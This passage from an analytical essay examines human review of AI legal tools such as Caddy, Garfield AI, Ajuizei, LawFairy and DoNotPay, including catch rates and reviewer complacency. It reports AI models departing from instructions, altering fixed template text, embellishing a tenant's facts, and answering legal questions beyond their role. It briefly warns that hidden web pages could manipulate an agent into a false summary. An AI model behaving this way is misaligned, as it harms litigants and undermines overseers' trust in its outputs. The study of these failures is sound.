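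The number that matters to Carol is the remaining error, the share of all questions on which a wrong answer gets past the supervisor:

remaining error = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the second row, the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the supervisor catches 70% of the errors, so 10% × 0.3 = 3% of answers are still wrong after review. The formula assumes the supervisor's corrections are right.

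The adviser is a second check. If advisers noticed a third of the errors that supervisors missed, the 3% would fall to 2%. They may well notice that an answer doesn't fit Carol's circumstances, but they are less likely to notice a mistake about the law, because they asked Caddy a question they couldn't answer themselves and a more senior colleague has just approved its answer.

Neither i.AI nor Citizens Advice seems to have published a catch rate. They could estimate one by planting errors in the answers supervisors review, as long as someone intercepted any that supervisors missed. If supervisors caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. If the tool were wrong 10% of the time, between 1.7% and 4.3% of its answers would then still be wrong after review. That range is wide, but it would be much more informative than the approval rate.

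### Hurried and trusting reviewers

The catch rate depends on how carefully supervisors read. If it drops from 70% to 40% on a busy afternoon, the error rate after review doubles from 3% to 6%. If a supervisor clicks thumbs up every time, the full 10% of errors get through and the approval rate is 100%. A rising approval rate can therefore mean that the AI has improved or that supervisors have stopped checking.

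A better AI could make the checking worse, because a supervisor who has read two hundred good drafts in a row may start to skim. If the AI's error rate halves from 10% to 5% but the share of errors the supervisor catches falls from 70% to 40%, the share of wrong answers that reach clients stays at 3%.

How often this happens in advice work is unknown, but i.AI has figures on routine approval for another of its tools, Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. *Insights* summarises a 2025 evaluation in which 125 reviewers checked the themes Consult suggested for more than 85,000 responses. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses and spent only 19 seconds on each. Sorting a comment is easier than checking a point of debt law, so 19 seconds may have been enough. The summary doesn't include the number of wrong themes the reviewers let through.

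In an earlier evaluation of Consult, reviewers made no changes for 64% to 69% of responses, but for 83% of responses, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as the AI. This suggests that reviewers often disagreed about the same response, and that whether a suggestion passed depended partly on who read it.

A slower review can lead to a very different assessment of an AI. *Building better frontline services* reports that i.AI had experts examine 277 cases in which an AI checked patients' medicines. The AI detected every known prescribing problem, but it found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned badly about the individual patient. A supervisor with a few minutes to check a plausible draft could easily miss that kind of mistake about Carol.

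Supervisors are also likely to be busy. AdviceUK, a separate network of around 700 advice organisations, surveyed its members in early 2026. Of the 188 that responded, 95% said casework had become more complex, and 71% said advice staff worked unpaid hours (*Trusted Advice When It Matters*, 2026).

### Letters checked by the adviser who made the call

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity that runs the National Debtline advice service, has published more detail on what its reviewers found. After an advice session, the Trust sends the client a letter confirming the advice. These letters are often long and generic, so it piloted an AI that uses the call transcript, the adviser's notes and the client's record to write a letter tailored to the client.

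Twenty advisers took part in each of two pilots. For every letter, they answered four questions about its quality, which Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports as follows.

| Advisers' assessment | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Leaves something out | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Includes something it shouldn't | 39.8% | 25.4% |
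| Has inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No fault on any of the four | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The advisers also rated each letter green (fine to send), amber (usable after an edit of less than two to three minutes) or red (unsuitable even with a quick edit). *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026), by the Trust's strategy director, reports that over 45% were ready to send and a further 47% needed small edits. The detailed figures differ slightly, at 48.1% green, 44.6% amber and 7.3% red.

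The 92% includes letters that misstated the advice. In the second pilot, 18.9% of the letters repeated the advice incorrectly, but only 7.3% got a red rating. Even if every red letter was among the incorrect ones, more than one letter in ten misstated the advice and still counted as usable. The ratings may cover both pilots, in which case the gap is larger. Presumably most of these letters were amber, and a short edit would have fixed them. But a mistake such as a wrong date or the wrong creditor to pay first can be quick to correct and still do a lot of harm if nobody corrects it.

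Advisers rated slightly more letters green than they found free of faults, so they must have passed a few in which they had noted a problem. These problems may have been as minor as a clumsy sentence.

These advisers had an advantage over Caddy's supervisors, because they had given the advice themselves and could compare the letter with what they remembered. They also answered four specific questions about each letter. In routine use an adviser might glance at the letter and send it, so keeping those questions could be worth the extra time. Even then, if the adviser's original advice was wrong, a letter that repeated it accurately would pass.

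Joseph writes that staff must always review the AI's output. The Trust is less definite in its presentation. It expects to need "some level of human oversight" and lists "How good is good enough?" among the questions still to settle. It also plans to test its assumption that clearer letters lead to better results for clients.

### What approval costs

The four minutes for a Caddy answer include the drafting and any wait, so the supervisor spends less time than that on each one. If each of the network's 2.8 million clients led to one question and each review took three minutes, reviews would take 140,000 hours a year, or about 85 full-time posts. That is roughly a third of a post for each of 270 organisations.

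Supervisors already answered advisers' questions before the tool was introduced, so much of the reviewing isn't new work. If answering a question used to take a supervisor eight minutes and reviewing the tool's answer takes three, the supervisor saves five minutes per question. But advisers may ask more questions because the tool is quick and easy to use, and the saving would disappear if they asked nearly three times as many.

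Reviewing every letter would add work for staff at the Money Advice Trust, whose present letters go out automatically. Reading 100,000 letters at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or two full-time posts, not counting edits. In return, the Trust would get more personal letters, which it says would have cost far too much to write by hand.

Money alone may not be enough, because supervisors who approve answers must be able to recognise a wrong one. Citizens Advice is short of experienced supervisors, and AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) warns that experienced advisers are leaving for better-paid jobs.

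### Plans to skip the supervisor

Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and by March 2025 the team was considering this for experienced advisers. It would save time, and the approver would have spoken to the client. But someone would have to decide which questions are low-risk, and Alaska's court system found that very hard. The client would also lose the second opinion, which is most valuable when an experienced adviser is wrong but feels sure of the answer.

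Another plan is a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor. Checking an answer once and reusing it is efficient and allows a much more careful check. The risk is then in matching answers to cases, because a correct answer about one kind of debt may be wrong for Carol's. Someone also has to withdraw outdated answers when the law changes, or the bank will have the same problem as Dana's packet.

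It isn't clear whether Citizens Advice has already relaxed the rule. The *Caddy* summary, written when six offices had the tool, describes a supervisor checking every answer. *Building better frontline services* reports that by mid-2026 more than 40 offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it. There, i.AI describes the tool as sending responses for human checks "when needed". This could be a change in practice or just loose wording, and Citizens Advice doesn't appear to have announced a new policy. If supervisors no longer see every answer, the argument about immigration accreditation would need another basis.

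i.AI also reports a 90% approval rating for Caddy from advisers. This seems to measure how much they like the tool, so it doesn't mean that the supervisors' 80% has improved.

### People who never reach an adviser

Having two people check an answer helps only those who can reach the first of them. In AdviceUK's survey, 51% of organisations had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. The 188 that replied were 28% of AdviceUK's members, and those under most pressure may have been more likely to respond. But a poll of 3,014 people in the UK, commissioned by AdviceUK, also suggests that advice is hard to get. Among those who had sought free, independent advice, 31% couldn't get it, were still waiting or had waited more than a month for help with at least one problem. Help that takes a month may come too late for someone with a court deadline.

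Suppose 100 people need an answer. A service with supervisors reaches 70 of them, and 3% of its answers are still wrong, so about 68 people get a correct answer, two get a wrong one and 30 get nothing. A chatbot that answers the public directly and is wrong 10% of the time would give 90 correct answers and ten wrong ones. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what the 30 people who get nothing from the service would do instead. Many would probably ask a general chatbot, since 35% of the adults in the poll had already used AI for advice or information on this sort of problem. They would then get unreviewed answers anyway, perhaps from a tool with worse sources.

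The Greater Manchester group is trying a compromise with Sparky, a chatbot that answers general energy questions at any hour and passes complex queries from vulnerable users to an adviser. The group has discussed with the national organisation how Sparky could become part of a version of Caddy for clients, according to Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025). The nomination gives no figures on how often Sparky is wrong or fails to refer someone it should.

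A public chatbot would also leave people out, but different people. In AdviceUK's poll, 57% of those aged 25 to 34 had used AI for advice, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Carol's adviser can use Caddy for her even if she would never use a chatbot herself.

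## Court forms written by experts, with AI filling in parts

Lawyers can do most of the work once, by writing a court form and the questions that lead people through it, rather than checking every answer the AI gives each client. The AI then does only a few limited tasks, such as turning a person's story into answers on the form, asking for missing facts or rewording a statement.

With an expert-written form, lawyers have already settled the legal text, and the litigant mainly has to check the facts, which she knows best. In the petition against a building contractor that the National Center for State Courts reproduces, the chatbot instead wrote the legal text and left blanks for the facts. It also told the homeowner to consult a lawyer about the legal requirements, which is little help to someone whose claim is probably too small to interest one.

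### How a guided interview works

Lawyers have had software for creating such forms since the 1980s. They write a template with blanks, a question for each blank, and rules that decide which questions and paragraphs to include. An interview for Dana's eviction case might ask every tenant whether anything in the apartment is broken. If she clicks "yes", it asks what broke, when it broke and when she told the landlord, and it puts her answers under the right defence. Otherwise, it skips to the next topic. The same answers always produce the same document, so lawyers can test the rules before release.

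An interview can also keep people from leaving out a defence, an omission most other checks can't catch. If everyone gets a question about repairs, Dana doesn't need to know beforehand that her heating matters.

LawHelp Interactive, an American service, has produced over a million free document packages in each of the last several years, according to *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025). Its interviews are weakest where a form needs a long statement in the person's own words. For example, people in Washington State seeking a court order against domestic violence reach an empty box halfway through and have to describe what happened largely on their own.

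The two researchers suggest adding a button that opens a chat. The model would have access to the answers the person had already given, ask for the information a good statement needs, and write a draft. It would then ask the person whether the draft was accurate and complete. If they changed anything, the model would check the new version against the requirements again before the text went into the form.

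LawHelp Interactive also lets a legal aid lawyer or another advocate review and edit a person's answers. Lauritsen and Westermann propose giving this reviewer an AI assessment of the statement. That could save time, but a reviewer who starts from the AI's list of problems may search less carefully for problems the AI missed.

### What the experiment tested

Lauritsen and Westermann tested a simpler version of the idea, using a November 2024 release of GPT-4o. They chose three kinds of document: a tenant's letter about a problem in an apartment, a contract of sale, and an employment contract based on a fixed template. For each, they wrote requirements and five flawed drafts, most of which lacked necessary facts.

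The model first compared a draft with the requirements and returned a list of questions for the user. Its instructions allowed only one question per flaw and none about anything outside the requirements. The researchers wrote the answers themselves. The model then used the draft and the answers to write a corrected document, which the researchers checked.

| Document | Questions covered everything missing | Final text met the requirements | No invented facts |
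|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about an apartment | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contract of sale | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model was good at finding gaps. It even generated questions about how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied, although the requirements didn't mention either point. These questions were sensible, but they went against the model's instructions.

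The model was much worse at leaving the fixed text unchanged. The employment template had five slots, including a yes-or-no choice that decided whether the contract had a section on seminar days. The model was supposed to change nothing else, but it frequently added dates or altered numbers in the fixed passages. In one contract it also got the yes-or-no rule wrong.

The researchers note that this may not matter when a template is only a starting point. On a court form it could matter a great deal, because lawyers have checked the fixed text. Instructing the model in a prompt to leave that text unchanged doesn't guarantee that it will. A fairly simple solution is to have ordinary software apply the rules and put the answers into the slots, so that the model has no access to the rest of the form.

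The perfect score on invented facts is weak evidence that the model rarely invents them. Even if the 15 documents had been a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 18%, by the formula used for Alaska's test questions. Lauritsen and Westermann also counted only entirely new facts as inventions. One tenant wrote that a leak had ruined her computer. The model called it "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added that the damage had caused financial loss. The tenant had not mentioned using it for work. If she signed the letter and the landlord's lawyer asked about that work, she might have no answer.

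A contract for the sale of a car may contain a less obvious mistake. In the seller's draft, the buyer was to pick up the car on 20 December. The model's questions covered the car, the price, the seller's name and liability for defects, but not the date of the sale. It then gave 20 December as the date of both the contract and the sale. This may be wrong, because people often agree on a sale before the buyer collects the goods. But the date came from the seller's draft, so it didn't count as invented.

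The experiment had no real users. The researchers knew what each document should contain, so the results don't show whether a frightened tenant would answer the questions correctly or notice an embellishment. The model is also old, and newer models probably follow a template better.

### An agent that uses the website itself

In a guided interview, the person fills in the form or at least sees it. *LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025) tested an AI agent that operates websites for the user. The user types a request, and a language model plans how to carry it out. The software then gives the model a web page's code, usually with a screenshot in which every button and field is numbered. The model chooses an action, such as clicking or typing, and the software performs it. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches the step limit.

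The researchers tried it on 15 tasks that someone in Québec might need to do. Twelve involved finding information, such as the rental dispute office nearest a given postal code. The other three were filling in an online legal application and booking two appointments.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each completed 13 of 15 tasks (86.7%), and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 12 (80%). GPT-4o took about a minute and a half per task, compared with seven minutes for Claude and twelve for DeepSeek. The paper describes three failures each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but these totals imply two.

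No model could find a court decision exactly 23 pages long from a particular two-week period. Only Claude solved the other complex search. One of the bookings used an external form, which Claude completed in 15 steps. GPT-4o failed to complete it, and DeepSeek failed after 50 repetitive steps.

Users can at least notice failures like these. A tenant whose agent gets stuck on a booking page won't receive a confirmation. She is much less likely to notice a wrong fact in a form the agent submitted.

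All three models completed the application, but the researchers tested only one form, on a mock website they had built, and supplied the personal details in advance. The test therefore didn't show whether an agent could extract the right facts from a confused story. Nobody intervened after the initial request, and the agent is designed to submit the form itself and then give the user a confirmation number. Newer agents can surely complete more of these tasks, so they can also submit more forms that nobody has read.

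The agent should ask for approval at a few important steps rather than at every click, because few people would read 50 requests carefully. It can usually search and read without approval. The user should confirm the court and the form before the agent enters any personal details, since even a perfectly completed form is useless in the wrong court. The user should then check the facts entered in the form. The agent should also need the user's approval to submit the form, make a payment or book anything, because these actions can be hard to undo.

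The software should enforce these stops by disabling the submit button until she has confirmed. It should also fill the confirmation screen with facts taken directly from the form, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. Tan and Benyekhlef warn that someone could manipulate an agent with a web page that only agents can see, and a manipulated agent might write a false summary too.

### One misread date

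Suppose Dana describes her broken heater like this: "It stopped working in January and I texted my landlord. On June 3 he said he'd send someone, but nobody came." She sent the text on 12 January and first missed her rent on 1 June.

The form has a field for the date Dana first told the landlord about the problem, and the AI enters 3 June. As with the car, the date is real but belongs to a different event. Because the AI seems to have the date already, it doesn't ask her for it. The landlord can now argue that Dana complained about the heating only after she had stopped paying.

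| Design | Where the wrong date appears | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Guided interview without AI | Nowhere, unless Dana enters it herself | A rule that compares the dates |
| Form with answers filled in by AI | In its own box, next to the question | Dana reading the box, or the same rule |
| Statement reworded by AI | In the middle of a paragraph | Dana reading the paragraph closely |
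| Web agent without a confirmation step | In a form the court already has | The landlord's reply, or Dana's phone at trial |
| Review by a court employee | In the form on the employee's screen | Comparing it with Dana's original words |

Dana has the best chance of noticing the mistake if the form shows the sentence that the AI used. "On June 3 he said he'd send someone" obviously doesn't answer when she told him. A simple rule couldn't supply the right date, but it could flag the gap of almost five months between the breakdown and the complaint for Dana to check. The form could also have her open the text message and copy the date from it.

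Rewording makes the error harder to see. The sentence "After enduring months without heat, I notified my landlord on June 3, 2026" sounds convincing, and the date does appear in Dana's account. She might be so pleased with the sentence that she doesn't check it.

A court employee who sees only the finished form has no reason to doubt the date of 3 June. If the software keeps Dana's original account beside the form, the employee can ask when she sent the text. The National Center for State Courts suggests that courts consider using AI to check whether filings are sufficient, but a check for missing answers would pass this form because the box isn't empty.

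No experiments appear to have tested which of these displays helps litigants find a wrong date. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant one wrong date in each person's form and count how many people corrected it.

### A court's own attempt in Brazil

Brazil's small-claims courts let people bring claims of up to 20 times the monthly minimum wage without a lawyer. A person can explain the problem to a court employee, who puts the claim in writing, a procedure called *atermação*. A paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2026), a collection of Brazilian legal research, proposes using AI to help the litigant and the employee organise the account, structure the claim and identify useful documents. This would be a good place for a human check, because the employee could question the litigant before the claim was filed.

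However, no Brazilian court seems to have published a description of a working service in which AI drafts the claim and an employee reviews it. A 2025 inventory from TRT14, a regional labour court, lists AquiTemJT, which another labour court uses widely to record claims, but the tool's AI chat was still being planned.

The state court of Paraná has gone further with Ajuizei, an AI assistant for its online small-claims form. The paper *Ajuizei*, by Salmoria, Kindinger and Souza, describes how the assistant's design changed. Salmoria is a judge at the court, and the other two work in its innovation laboratory.

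The first prototype relied entirely on generative AI. It often lost the claimant's name during the conversation, made up content and skipped essential questions, which left people with incomplete forms. The team then switched to fixed questions for names, addresses and similar details, and used ordinary software to store the answers. The AI still wrote the preview of the form and turned the person's story into a statement of facts and requests. After the change, the tool lost information much less often.

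The AI still made mistakes in this smaller role. In a simulated claim about a phone that never arrived, it summarised the facts correctly and suggested suitable requests, but it took "crowded shop" to mean there was a witness. It also handled insults badly, even when they were part of what had happened and belonged in the claim, as they would for someone reporting that a shopkeeper called him a "vagabundo" (roughly, a bum).

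The assistant failed to recognise that child custody and tax disputes don't belong in a small-claims court. It also answered questions about deadlines and compensation that required legal judgement. A fixed question about the type of dispute might have caught the custody case at the start.

The previews sometimes left out important information that the software had stored. This is a serious fault in a system that relies on the user's approval, because users may not notice that something is missing, or may think they have to start again. Several of these problems may have come from the Microsoft platform the team used, and the team expected more advanced models to reduce or remove them.

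The team has since rebuilt Ajuizei on other software. People can now switch between chatting and filling in the form directly, so the two may produce conflicting answers. If Dana had typed 12 January in the box and the chat had produced 3 June, the safest design would show her both dates and make her choose which one counts.

In late 2025 the court was still developing the system and had planned a pilot with real users in two judicial districts. The new version includes an administrative module for court offices, but Salmoria and colleagues don't describe employees checking the AI's drafts there. They conclude that tools of this kind reduce rework and make claims easier to understand, but give no figures from real cases to support this.

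### What expert-written forms can miss

An expert has to write each form and keep it current, so this approach makes sense mainly for common disputes. Suppose an interview takes 200 hours to build and 40 hours a year to maintain. With 5,000 users in the first year, that is about three minutes of expert time per person. With 50 users, it is almost five hours per person, and a lawyer might as well help them directly.

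An interview that still used the old five-day deadline would mislead every California tenant who used it until someone corrected it. The form in Paraná follows a 2024 court regulation, so the team had to check its design against the regulation and will have to recheck it if the regulation changes.

Forms can also exclude facts that don't fit them. Ajuizei's second prototype allowed no more than three defendants. If the lawyers who wrote Dana's interview didn't think to ask whether the landlord had promised to deduct the cost of an electric heater from her rent, she may not mention it. The form should end with an open question about anything else the judge should know. The AI's follow-up questions may be most useful here, and GPT-4o's tendency to ask about more than the requirements could be an advantage.

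No one knows whether guided forms lead to better results in court than complaints that people draft freely with a chatbot. LawHelp Interactive produces a million packages a year, so people do use such forms, but that count doesn't show how their cases turned out.

Helping people with their statements may also get a service into legal trouble. Lauritsen and Westermann expect some lawyers to attack it as unauthorised legal practice or even "coaching the witness". The second objection is partly justified, because "Did you tell him before you stopped paying?" could remind Dana of her text message but could also show a less honest tenant which answer would help. "When did you first tell him?" is a less risky question. Lauritsen and Westermann also think the court and the other side should know when a litigant has had AI help.

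Who runs the service may matter as much as how it works. Paraná's court is building its own tool. But Macia (2026), in *Justiça atende OAB-RJ e proíbe site de vender petições*, reports that in October 2026 another Brazilian court banned a website that sold petitions based on people's accounts of their cases, after a challenge by the Rio de Janeiro bar association. Guerra and Barthasar (2026), in *A proibição da Resolve Juizado pelo TRF2*, treat the ban as a question of how much work the law can reserve for lawyers in courts where people may appear without one.

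## Client approval and solicitor accountability at Garfield AI, and the DoNotPay case

Garfield AI sells documents for small claims, like the website that the Brazilian court banned. But Garfield is itself a law firm, so its solicitors are accountable for everything its software writes. It handles debt claims of up to £10,000 in England and Wales. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it as the country's first purely AI-based law firm.

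Philip Young, who spent his career as a commercial litigator in London, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young told the Law Gazette, a newspaper for solicitors, that the system "can do everything apart from conducting the oral arguments". Clients who don't hire a barrister therefore speak for themselves at the hearing.

### From an unpaid invoice to a claim

Suppose a café owes Priya, a web designer, £2,400. She uploads her invoice and any written contract. According to Garfield's podcast, *Litigating AI*, the software checks that she has a valid small debt claim and isn't too late to sue, and calculates the interest she could claim. It also checks whether the café's company seems able to pay.

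Priya can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the café still doesn't pay, Garfield can start a claim, reply to a defence or ask for a default judgment. It can also prepare the documents and written argument for a trial. Once the claim has started, the firm takes the small fixed costs that the court rules allow a claimant to recover.

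Garfield AI uses a language model for only part of this work. In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*, Young described a hybrid system in which a rule-based program has overall control. He says this makes hallucinations much rarer. The design resembles a form written by experts in which AI fills in parts.

### The conditions of approval

The SRA spent eight months examining the firm before it agreed to five safeguards, which deal with different errors.

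Garfield isn't allowed to propose case law, so it can't invent a court decision. This restriction probably does Priya little harm, because most small debt claims depend on what the parties agreed and who paid. But the model could still misread her contract, and if an earlier decision would help her, Garfield won't propose it.

The software also can't take any step until the client approves it, so Priya can stop a letter or claim she doesn't want and correct the facts. She is less likely to notice a legal mistake, for the reasons the experiments on lay people suggest.

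Client approval is also likely to catch errors that hurt the client much more often than errors in the client's favour. Suppose Priya delivered the website late and agreed on the phone to take £400 off the price. Neither the invoice nor the contract shows this, so the draft claim is for the full £2,400. Priya is the only person on her side who could correct the figure, and doing so would cost her £400.

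The third safeguard was closer oversight of claims during the launch phase. It helps most with faults that repeat, such as a mistake in how the software calculates interest, because a lawyer can find them while the firm has few clients.

Named solicitors are also responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. This gives them a strong reason to look for errors, since a solicitor can lose the right to practise, but it doesn't detect errors by itself or guarantee that they will be caught. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, describes how another large firm, Pinsent Masons, referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after misleading the High Court with the results of an AI search.

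Finally, the firm must have insurance. If Garfield negligently let Priya miss the time limit for suing, the insurer could compensate her. It probably wouldn't pay for a mistake in facts she had supplied and approved. The SRA describes the insurance as protection for clients, so the café owner can't count on it if Garfield's client sues him for too much.

### Checking every document, or only a sample

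At launch, Young was personally checking everything Garfield produced. He acknowledged that this wouldn't be viable if the service became popular, and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. A lawyer would then read the documents where a mistake was likely or would do serious harm, plus some of the rest.

A hypothetical month shows the advantage. Garfield produces 1,000 documents, of which 900 are routine and 100 are risky, such as witness statements and replies to counterclaims. An error appears in 10% of the risky documents and 1% of the routine ones, making 19 errors in all. The table assumes that the lawyer notices every error in the documents she reads.

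| What the lawyer reads | Documents read | Errors stopped | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 19 | 0 |
| A random sample | 145 | About 3 | About 16 |
| All the risky documents and 5% of the routine ones | 145 | About 10 | About 9 |

Risk-based sampling catches more than three times as many errors as random sampling for the same amount of reading. It still misses nearly half of all errors, mostly in documents judged not worth reading.

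The sample includes 45 routine documents mainly to test whether routine documents are safe. If 5% of all routine documents were wrong instead of 1%, the lawyer would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error that month. She could then warn the affected clients, since a law firm, unlike Beagle+, knows who they are.

Garfield doesn't seem to have announced the move to sampling. In April 2026 Young told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents before they went out if a language model had helped create them. This may be slightly narrower than checking everything, since it would leave out any letter that the rule-based program assembled alone.

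The firm can probably afford these checks for now. Clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year. If each claim involved five documents and a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, the checking would take about 500 hours, or less than a third of a full-time post. But the firm's low prices limit how long a lawyer can spend on each check. If a lawyer's time costs the firm £60 an hour, two minutes of checking use up the whole fee for a £2 reminder.

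There don't appear to be any published error rates either. Young said at the launch that the firm could "track mathematically the quality of the results", and said in 2026 that lawyers adjusted Garfield's work comparatively rarely. That is a high approval rate, but, as with Caddy, it doesn't show how many errors the lawyers miss.

Young went further and told Thomas that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". This could be true if lawyers sometimes replace correct text with their own mistakes. But if lawyers rarely change anything, they can't be making many documents worse. The remaining risks are delay, cost and a client who reads less carefully because she thinks a lawyer has already checked. These are real disadvantages, but they don't show that the drafts are safe without a check. To find out whether the review does more harm than good, the firm would need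 to compare the errors its lawyers stop with the errors they introduce.

### The trial at Wandsworth

In May 2026 a Garfield client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, went to trial at Wandsworth County Court in London. Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said a hospitality business owed her £7,000 in fees. The business denied it and counterclaimed.

Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes how she used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial. It wrote the letter before the claim, the claim itself and the response to the counterclaim. It also drafted a questionnaire about how the court should manage the case, wrote four witness statements and put together the trial documents.

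Taquidir then decided not to represent herself. Young asked the clerks at a barristers' chambers he knew for the names of junior barristers. Taquidir chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial. The hearing took three hours and included extensive cross-examination, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). The judge later awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

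Legal Cheek also reports that no lawyer handled the work before the trial. This is hard to reconcile with what Young had told Thomas a month earlier, since a language model presumably helped to write the witness statements. Perhaps no lawyer drafted anything but one read the drafts. If so, the case shows what AI can do when a lawyer checks its work.

The only reported price seems to be the $500 (a little under £400) in the headline of PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. The headline doesn't mention that Taquidir also had a barrister, and the price probably excludes the barrister's fees and the court's.

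Li may have made a large difference. The case depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement and on what terms, so the judge had to decide whom to believe. Li found Garfield's documents "more than sufficient", as NDTV reports, but called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise".

Young takes it as a compliment that the judge did not comment on the papers, even though Garfield's name appeared throughout them. The lack of comment is mildly encouraging, because the other side's lawyers had good reason to point out any invented fact or procedural mistake. But the judgment is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the documents helped the judge or merely did no harm.

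One win also can't show how Garfield affects the average case. Taquidir might have won with papers she wrote herself, especially with Li to present them. Most of Garfield's cases settled before a court ruling, according to PYMNTS, so those that reach trial are unusual. A firm is also more likely to publicise a win than a loss, so this win could have made the news even if nine other clients had lost at trial.

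Garfield reports that it has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, or roughly £800 for each claim started. These totals don't settle the question either, because some claims are presumably still running and debtors may not have paid the resolved ones in full. We also don't know how much the creditors would have collected by sending their own letters.

Researchers could get better evidence by offering Garfield to a random half of the creditors who apply, leaving the rest to use the court's ordinary forms, and comparing how much money each group has collected a year later. They should also record what happened to the people these creditors sued.

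Young's best argument is that the case would not have existed without Garfield, because Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers. Taquidir herself said that recovering the money had seemed too stressful, expensive and time-consuming. If her experience is typical, much of Garfield's benefit comes from claims that creditors would otherwise have abandoned.

### What cheaper claims mean for defendants

Dana, Carol and most of the other people in danger of a default judgment are defendants, but Garfield is built for claimants. Its users range from sole traders to big corporations, and law firms can use it to bring more small debt claims without hiring more staff.

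Many of these creditors have a good case. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber, who said that some customers refuse to pay because they know it isn't worth suing them. Helping a plumber collect what he is owed improves access to justice as much as helping a tenant keep her home.

But cheaper claims mean more defendants, and Garfield asks only the creditor to approve the facts. The café owner would have to remember Priya's £400 discount, realise that it matters and raise it in time. If he doesn't respond, Garfield can apply for judgment in default, and he may owe the full £2,400.

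Suppose cheap software leads to 1,000 extra claims, 5% of them ask for too much, and half of the defendants never respond. Then about 25 people have a judgment against them for more than they owe, while perhaps 950 creditors have brought a sound claim they would otherwise have dropped. The real numbers are unknown, because Garfield doesn't seem to publish how many of its claims end in default judgment.

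Young replies that Garfield is good for defendants too, because they get properly presented claims in an area where many people have no lawyer. He has a point, since a café owner can check a clear list of invoices much more easily than a bag of unsorted papers. Garfield's letters also disclose that they come from an AI. The software reviews the debtor's answer before drafting a response, so a misunderstanding may be resolved before anyone sues.

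However, a clear claim helps only a defendant who reads it and replies, and it may frighten someone into paying money he doesn't owe. Garfield could reduce this risk by asking every client, before a claim starts, whether the debtor has paid anything, complained about the work or agreed a different price. Priya could still lie, but that would be harder for her than leaving a fact out.

The balance might change if Garfield moves into small claims about housing disrepair, which Young has named as a possible next area. Tenants, who usually have less money than their landlords, would then be the ones who could sue more cheaply.

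### LawFairy's coded rules

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. It checks whether people qualify for a British visa, settlement or citizenship, so most of its users are not in a court case. A report costs £149.

LawFairy reaches its conclusions by following coded decision paths, not by using a language model. In Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026), its founder, Raj Panasar, explains that the firm built these paths from the immigration rules and that lawyers validated them. The same facts always give the same result, and a reviewer can trace each result to the rule behind it. According to the Law Gazette, the firm uses generative AI only to make the interface clearer.

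LawFairy's human check therefore comes almost entirely before release. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that the firm tested the system thousands of times, partly with immigration lawyers, and that Panasar thinks it needs no ongoing supervision as a result. He found that both the SRA and the firm's insurers were interested in being able to audit the system's decisions. An insurer that asks how a system works before covering it is in effect reviewing it too, although mainly to judge how much it might have to pay.

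Coded rules can be wrong or incomplete, even though they can't hallucinate, and then everyone with the same facts gets the same wrong answer. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned in Thomas's article that the system might not detect when someone's situation falls under an exception that the rules leave out. Thousands of tests won't reveal this if the testers didn't think of the exception either. LawFairy says that it flags cases that call for judgement, such as whether a person is credible, and that users can bring in a regulated adviser at any point, but someone whose exception the system has missed may not know to ask for one.

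Lund also doubts that existing complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. Thomas found no other country that had followed the SRA in authorising such firms.

### The "robot lawyer" that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay tried to help people with small claims as early as 2018 (Artificial Lawyer, *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?*, 2025). It sold its service to Americans as "the world's first robot lawyer", with no regulated law firm behind it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a case against the company in September 2024. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

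The FTC's *Complaint* describes what DoNotPay advertised to subscribers, who typically paid $36 every two months. The company said they could sue anyone at the press of a button, and promised an "ironclad" demand letter, all the forms for a small claims case and a script to read in court. Its website attributed a quotation comparing the service favourably with human lawyers to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

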